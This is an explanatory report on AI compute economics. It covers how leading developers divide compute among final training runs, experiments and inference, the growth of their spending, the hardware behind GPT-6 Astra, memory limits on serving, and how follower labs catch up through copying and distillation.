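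OpenAI's figures also leave out some use of its models. Microsoft runs them on its own computers for products such as Copilot, and until 2026 it paid for the compute and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, counts all the revenue from Claude on its cloud partners' services as its own and pays for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That compute made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's use might increase OpenAI's total compute by up to about 25%. If it added 25% in 2024, inference would have taken 41% of the combined total, compared with 26% of OpenAI's total alone.

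### A tenth to a quarter of R&D goes to final runs

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's R&D spending went to final training runs, including both pretraining and later stages. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared a year of R&D spending from the companies' accounts with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, because companies pay for training some months before a release. They converted each model's estimated training FLOP into dollars. When a company had released both a base model and a further-trained version of it, they counted the base model's training only once.

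Price, utilization and some of the FLOP counts are uncertain, so the calculation was repeated 50,000 times with values drawn from a plausible range for each. The OpenAI share comes from the earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs | Share of FLOP if other work used chips half as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 18% |
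| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 37% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 22% |

These are shares of spending, and experiments usually yield fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs. But even if the other work achieved only half the utilization of final runs, final runs would still account for a minority of the FLOP at all three companies, as the last column shows. For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's R&D FLOP, their utilization would have had to be more than nine times that of the other work. At MiniMax, 3.4 times would be enough.

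The margins of error are wide. Excluding its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share has a median of 12.2% and a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, about a factor of two either way. Uncertainty about price and utilization alone can produce a range this wide because each draw applies the same price and utilization to every model, so errors in the models' costs don't cancel out. The same factor would put Z.ai's share between roughly 6% and 25%.

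The Hailuo models make MiniMax's 22.6% share for final training runs much less certain. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. If the other models cost their median estimates, final runs took about 16% of R&D compute spending at the bottom of that range and nearly half at the top. MiniMax's R&D compute spending is also uncertain. This comparison puts it at $141 million for four quarters, but Epoch AI's other analysis gives $142 million for just the last three. If the three-quarter figure is right, the total for the year was higher and the share of final runs was lower. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its R&D figure covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

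For OpenAI, the result depends mostly on GPT-4.5, a large model released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the model's training cost from the size of the cluster and how long the training run lasted, because it had better evidence for these than for the FLOP used to train it. That evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
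| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

At the middle of each range, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $390 million, most of the estimated $480 million for all final runs. GPT-4o, with between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would add only about $50 million at 25% utilization. Even at the top of all three ranges, which is unlikely, GPT-4.5 would have taken only 24% of the year's R&D spending. The accounting assumption matters less, because if OpenAI spreads its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D spending rises to $6 billion and final runs' share falls to 8%.

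### Where the rest goes

OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. Denain and Wu say this other spending covers experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released, but the estimates can't be broken down by use.

Testing ten ideas, each with a tenth of the final training run's compute, uses as much compute as the final run. Developers can test most ideas on far smaller models, but some methods that work well in small runs fail in larger ones, so developers repeat the promising tests at increasing scale before committing to a final run. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of this testing.

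Companies also have a reason to buy more research compute as their researchers become more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If AI tools let researchers think up and program twice as many tests, a company that does not also buy more compute loses part of the benefit, because the new tests have to wait for chips. The exponents are assumptions, but the conclusion holds as long as progress depends on both inputs.

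No major AI company appears to publish a separate figure for synthetic data. The open projects described earlier do, but their figures vary too much to give a reliable estimate for these companies. For Olmo 3, generating data took more than three times as many GPU-hours as the final training runs. For Trinity Large, it took somewhat over a quarter as much chip capacity as training. Applied to OpenAI in 2024, these ratios would put synthetic data at anywhere from about 2% to 32% of its R&D spending.

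Anthropic has begun to publish a different breakdown. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures of progress inside AI companies. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, particularly if a large training run started or ended during it.

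Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log all its workloads in GPU-hours, classify them and publish the totals, with outside audits. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Their example log has separate labels for R&D, customer inference, internal inference and monitoring. Synthetic data could fit under either R&D or internal inference, so the log would need another label to show how much compute it takes.

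### Why people say inference takes most compute

In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but less than half as much on inference as on all R&D. People often say that most AI compute goes to inference, which seems to contradict these accounts. One reason may be that they compare inference with final runs only. Whether OpenAI's 2025 spending fits Erdil's theoretical equal split between training and inference also depends on what counts as training. It seems to fit if training includes all R&D, but if final runs again took a tenth of R&D spending, inference cost about ten times as much as they did.

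The statement can also refer to one model over its lifetime. DeepSeek's service used as many chip-hours in about two months as V3's training did, so a popular model that stays in service for a year will need far more compute for inference than for its final training run. During that time, its developer may use even more compute on research for the next model.

Companies' accounts also include some inference under R&D, because generating synthetic data and generating a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning both count as R&D. For example, a company might use a third of its compute to serve customers and the rest for R&D, with half of the R&D compute generating text. Inference would then take up two-thirds of its chip time, even though its accounts would record two-thirds of its compute spending as R&D.

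Finally, the statement may describe the whole industry, and the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates each developer's capacity in H100-equivalents, which count every AI chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. The last column divides each developer's capacity by about 16 million, Epoch AI's estimate of the world's working capacity if chips start running three months after sale.

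| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
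| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If chips took six months to go into operation, the world total would be about 12 million and the five developers' share would be 51%. Their share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable, because Google and Meta each divide a much larger stock of chips among several uses. Google allocates about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use its Gemini models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram.

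Most AI compute outside the five leading developers goes to smaller developers, companies that run open models, recommendation systems like Meta's, and models for images, biology or robotics. Much of this is probably inference, but nobody has published a full breakdown. If the five leading developers split their compute evenly between R&D and inference, inference would take most of the world total if it used more than half of everyone else's compute. If inference took only 40% of the leaders' compute, as at Anthropic in 2025, that threshold would be about 56%. It seems likely that inference exceeds both thresholds, so it could take most of the world's AI compute even if the leading developers use half or more of theirs for R&D.

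### Spending grows three- to fourfold a year

Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $18.8 billion in nine months | about $50 billion planned |

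Anthropic's spending has grown unevenly, nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion, or 4.2 times that of 2025. The table uses press reports for 2024 and 2025 and the filing for 2026, and the two sources are consistent. According to the filing, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves $2.4 billion of the press-reported total for the fourth quarter, which is between the $2.05 billion spent in the third quarter and the $3.39 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure over many years.

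Capacity can grow faster than spending as chips improve. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.74 million, because newer chips do more calculation for the same power. Its spending rose only 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025. Part of that difference arises because spending is counted over the whole year, while capacity is measured on its last day.

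Higher rental prices reduce how much compute a company gets for its money. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. After a 30% increase, four times the spending rents 3.1 times as many hours on the same chips.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of working capacity at the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After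 that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

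## Hardware for a frontier model: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest figure in Epoch's database of AI models. That is about 285 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

### Estimating the compute of a closed model

OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so outsiders cannot use the 6ND rule to estimate its training compute. They can instead multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the length of the run. When Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run, it takes the type and number of chips and the length of the run from the developer's statements or credible press reports.

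PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's figures, that a GB300, one of the Grace Blackwell chips, has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. At that ratio, 100,000 GB300s come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

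| Utilization, against the 16-bit peak | Days for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20% | 220 |
| 35% | 126 |
| 50% | 88 |

These are believable lengths for a training run, so the estimate fits the chip count, but so would much lower figures. At 15% to 35% utilization, and over a run of 90 to 165 days (the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5), 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would do 2.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is in the upper part of that range. Brockman said "more than" 100,000, which would move the range up, but an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

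Another model may have used more compute than Astra. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not among them, although Stewart reports that it scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in November, against Astra's 169. Anthropic may have used more compute than OpenAI, or used less but more effectively.

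### Chips, power and capital

At 35% utilization, an H100 does about 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Astra's training would therefore have needed about 310,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 750 million chip-hours.

Reinforcement learning would raise the number of chips needed, because chips do less useful work per hour in RL than in pretraining. If half the FLOP went to RL at 10% utilization, finishing in the same 100 days would take about 710,000 H100-equivalents. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model partly to "big bets" on both pretraining and RL, so RL's share could well be large.

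OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 100-day run on 310,000 of them would have used 18% of that capacity while it lasted, or 5% of the computing OpenAI could do in a year. The share was probably smaller by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold again that year, which would mean near 3.5 million H100-equivalents by then, and a run of Astra's size would have used 9% of them.

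A few years earlier, a run this large would have displaced much of OpenAI's other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had around 500,000. He said it would be "pretty irresponsible" to use half the company's chips for three months, since OpenAI also needed them for its users and experiments. OpenAI could train Astra because its stock of chips had grown enough that the run used only a modest share.

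The number of H100-equivalents that a gigawatt supports lets us convert a chip count into power and cost. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, with about 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power, however, so this ratio depends on its assumptions about which chips OpenAI had. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, uses 1.1 gigawatts and had capital costs of $35 billion, so it gets less computing from each watt. The capital cost in the OpenAI column comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

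| | At the ratio for OpenAI's data centres | At the ratio for New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 920,000 | 640,000 |
| Power for 310,000 | 0.34 gigawatts | 0.49 gigawatts |
| Capital cost of that capacity | $13 billion | $16 billion |
| Electricity over 100 days at full power | 0.8 terawatt-hours | 1.2 terawatt-hours |

A gigawatt is roughly enough for a million American homes, so the run drew as much power as 340,000 to 490,000 of them.

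The capital cost is far higher than the cost of the run because the hardware stays in use afterwards. If the data centre lasts five years and is always busy, each H100-equivalent costs its owner about $1.06 an hour, including running costs but not interest. At that rate, Astra's 750 million chip-hours cost $0.8 billion. At the October 2026 rental price for H100s, they would cost $2.1 billion. Scaling Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 (about $500 million for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) to a run of Astra's size gives $0.9 billion.

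Even $2.1 billion is 4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If half of that budget went to R&D, as in 2025, the final run took about 8% of R&D compute, close to the 9.6% that Denain and Wu estimated for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered GPT generation with about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most.

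Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (everything after it, including RL). Epoch AI roughly estimates that the methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, which uses made-up round numbers, a developer who once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match that model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The saving varies a lot between benchmarks.

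OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model enough post-training to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the means to do either. Scaling up post-training requires more high-quality tasks and many more experiments, and each experiment takes longer with a large model. Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding, so a long delay would have hurt OpenAI. A smaller model also costs less to serve, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then made a smaller one from it.

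GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. While post-training was about 1% of total training compute, multiplying it added little to the total. If it grew tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggested, it would match pretraining in eight months, and any further increase would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI also said its forecast could be wrong, for example because of shortages of good text and of tasks for RL.

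The forecast was right. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chip count and run length imply 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization, and the estimate for Astra is 1.9 to 8.7 times that. The forecast would hold even if the estimate for Astra were far off. By Epoch AI's range, GPT-4.5 was trained on at most 100,000 H100s, while Astra used more than 100,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast. Unless its chips worked much less efficiently, Astra could have used less compute only if its run was under 40% as long.

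Epoch AI thought either pretraining or RL could drive the increase, so the forecast doesn't show how much came from each. The figure may also exclude some of the compute used to create the model. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one.

### Against the long-run trend

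Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports faster growth for frontier language models, at fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips, running them for longer and buying better ones. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute.

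Astra's training used a record amount of compute, but less than these trends imply. Transformer reports that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Counting an H100 as about three A100s, as You does, makes Astra's run roughly 40 times as large. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. Over that time, growth of 4.3-fold a year would have multiplied compute by 165, and OpenAI's earlier pattern of a 100-fold increase per generation would have multiplied it by 10,000 over two generations. Astra also used only 1.9 times as much compute as Grok 4, released in July 2025, while the trend implies 5.5 times as much after 14 months.

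Missing data on other companies' models could explain some of this shortfall, but the slowdown in OpenAI's own series is too large to be explained that way. It fits Epoch AI's account that developers spent a year or more improving models through post-training, which took less compute. In September 2025 most leading models still used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

If the largest training runs again grow 4.3-fold a year from Astra's level, they will soon need more compute than any single data centre has today.

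| Date | Training compute | H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 310,000 |
| September 2027 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 million |
| September 2028 | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.8 million |
| September 2029 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 25 million |

Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If they are Blackwell chips, that is about 1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for the 2027 run in the table. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be enough for the 2028 run if the run lasted 165 days instead of 100. The 2029 run would need more computing power than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which total about 20 million H100-equivalents.

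### Linked chips for training, memory for serving

A stock of H100-equivalents is more useful for some purposes than others. In pretraining, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch, and each group calculates corrections to the parameters. The groups have to combine these corrections before the next batch so that every copy of the model stays the same. A slow connection or a broken chip can therefore delay all the others, so developers want the chips close together with very fast links.

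Breakdowns become a serious problem at Astra's size. Beam's pretraining run had one interruption for every 1,300 days of chip time. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every 19 minutes. OpenAI must have had either far more reliable hardware or software that kept most of the chips running when a few failed.

Serving users has no such common step. Each copy of the model handles its own requests, so a company can place copies in different cities, and a failure affects only the users of one copy. DeepSeek's largest group of linked chips for serving had 144 chips. Synthetic data can come from even more scattered chips, including old ones, because no user is waiting. RL falls in between, since the chips that generate attempts can be separate from those that update the model.

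Fast links still matter within each group. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips has about 1.9 times the serving capacity of a chip of the same generation in a group of eight.

A FLOP count understates how much memory matters for serving, because decoding spends much of its time reading parameters and caches. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, made up 63% of AI chip component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

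Kimi K2.6 gives a rough idea of what the extra memory makes possible. By Epoch AI's figures, the model takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and its cache takes about 4.5 GB for a 128,000-token conversation.

| | Eight H100s | Rack of 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Total HBM | 640 GB | 20,700 GB |
| Left for caches after one copy of the model | 140 GB | 20,200 GB |
| Conversations of 128,000 tokens | 31 | about 4,500 |
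| Conversations per chip | 4 | 63 |

The GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of the H100 but room for 16 times as many long conversations per chip. Most of the extra room comes from each chip's larger memory, about 288 GB compared with 80 GB. A group of eight GB300s would have room for about 400 such conversations, or 50 per chip. The rest comes from storing one copy of the parameters for every 72 chips instead of one for every eight.

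Agents use a lot of this memory because they keep long sessions open and return to the same text. When caches don't fit in HBM, operators move them to ordinary memory or disks, as SemiAnalysis describes, and have to move them back quickly. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested how much this helps by serving 512 coding sessions at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300 chips. With HBM alone, 60% of the prefill work was on text the system had already processed. Adding shared storage for caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells such storage and chose a test that suits it, but this repeated work is what one would expect when long sessions overflow HBM.

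### A different measure of capacity

Epoch AI has therefore built an index that compares chips by how much inference they can do. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. For a fixed workload, it expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of a GB300's. On agentic work, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

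In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agentic inference capacity grew faster because the newest chips improved much more in memory and links than in raw speed.

The 4.6 figure is modelled and depends on the workload. The gap would be smaller for short questions to a small model, because an H100 has enough memory for those. Lower precision may also explain part of the GB300's lead. Its peak speed with 4-bit numbers is about 7.6 times the H100's with 8-bit numbers, which a comparison in 8-bit FLOP/s leaves out.

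Capacity also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. In a benchmark published in November, a system with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips generated 48,900 tokens a second across 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per request. With five requests, it generated 804 a second, or about 161 per request. A growth rate for inference capacity therefore means little unless it compares systems at the same speed per user.

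### Supply and demand

Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. That average includes 2023, when quarterly additions to capacity were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 they have grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too, and its 2.6-fold rise in the past year suggests that it nearly does already. Stewart mentions signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

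| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.3-fold | since 2010 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| World computing capacity | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| World computing capacity, latest figure | 2.6-fold | one year |
| World capacity for agentic inference | 4.6-fold | one year |
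| Tokens processed, Google and all providers | about 10-fold | year to May 2026 |

World chip supply is unlikely to limit the largest training runs soon. Astra's 310,000 H100-equivalents were about 2% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. If the largest run grows 4.3-fold a year and world capacity grows 2.6-fold, that share will reach 10% in just over three years. The more immediate obstacles are linking so many chips together and taking them away from users and researchers.

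Serving is closer to the limit. Epoch AI supposed that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as Meta staff do or as some Apple engineers are allowed to. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's GB200 and GB300 chips could supply 6 billion at the end of 2025 if requests averaged 25,000 input tokens, but only 500 million if they averaged 128,000. That was enough for ordinary coding work, but perhaps not for agents with very long sessions. Both ends of the demand range are guesses about how work habits at two companies would spread, so the comparison is more useful for showing the importance of context length than for dating any shortage.

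If the number of tokens keeps growing tenfold a year and agentic capacity grows 4.6-fold, operators have to get about 2.2 times as many tokens from the same capacity each year. They can do this partly by using smaller models and reusing caches better. If that isn't enough, prices rise, and the 30% rise in GPU-hour prices in early 2026 suggests that this had already happened to some extent.

Memory is the tightest constraint on AI chip production, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many chips the industry can make up to 2027 from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it expects to ship. Chip output can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is over six times the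 capacity of the Astra run. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips.

Finished chips need data centres to run in, and a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by late 2028 must already be under way. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with threefold a year before that. More efficient chips would let its computing capacity grow faster than its power supply, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

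## How cheaply followers can catch up

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Press coverage mentioned this alongside the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported a month earlier as the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's shares fell sharply, and many people concluded that AI companies were spending billions on compute they did not need.

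### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure is what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run, at an assumed $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment changes or removes one part of a model to see how much it matters.) V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training are almost certainly too few to include training that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

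DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for training V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3's published size and gets 2.5 million, about 10% less, so V3 follows the known scaling laws. It still used little compute for its quality. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better.

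If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (10% to 23%), the R&D compute behind it cost $25 million to $58 million. That is roughly four to ten times the widely quoted cost of the final run, but about 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Including the research therefore raises the estimate but does not refute the argument that followers can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, still thought compute was important. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

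### Skipping the search

A better argument that followers can catch up cheaply is that they may not have to repeat the leaders' research. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 went to final training runs, and much of the rest went on finding out what works. A company that already knew what works could in principle build the same models for a tenth of the price. Denain and Wu say it could learn this from publications and rumours, by studying how a released model behaves, by training on its output, or simply from knowing that something is possible.

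Followers' final training runs can also take less compute. The table pairs three closed models with later open-weight models, which anyone can download. It uses scores on the Capabilities Index and compute estimates from Epoch AI.

| Closed model | Training FLOP | Score | Later open model | Training FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
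| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. It also thinks Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently, so the 119-fold difference in the middle row is not typical. Even if the last row is off by a factor of two or three, the reduction in compute would still be large.

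### Out-thinking the leaders, or copying them

Saving compute helps a follower catch up only if the leader cannot save as much, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both adopt the same technique. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

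A follower with little compute could try to innovate faster. Scarce compute encourages efficiency, and it led DeepSeek to develop compressed attention and GRPO, its RL method. A failed experiment also wastes less compute when the training run is small. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. The leaders also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Of the three routes Epoch AI considers, only innovation could put a follower ahead, and Epoch AI concludes that this route probably favours the leaders.

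Copying the leaders' methods is easier and sometimes quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. But even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time. Leaders can also use the methods that followers such as DeepSeek publish.

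If followers skipped the search, final training runs should account for a larger share of their R&D spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

### Training on a rival's answers

Followers can also send questions to a leading model and train their own model on its answers. This is usually called distillation, and it needs little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At R1's original price of $2.19 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about $8,800.

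Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could have yielded 100 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, these would cost $1 million. Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on them would take 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

How much compute this saves depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a series of smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, with these results:

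| Model | Active parameters | School competition maths (AIME) | Easier maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

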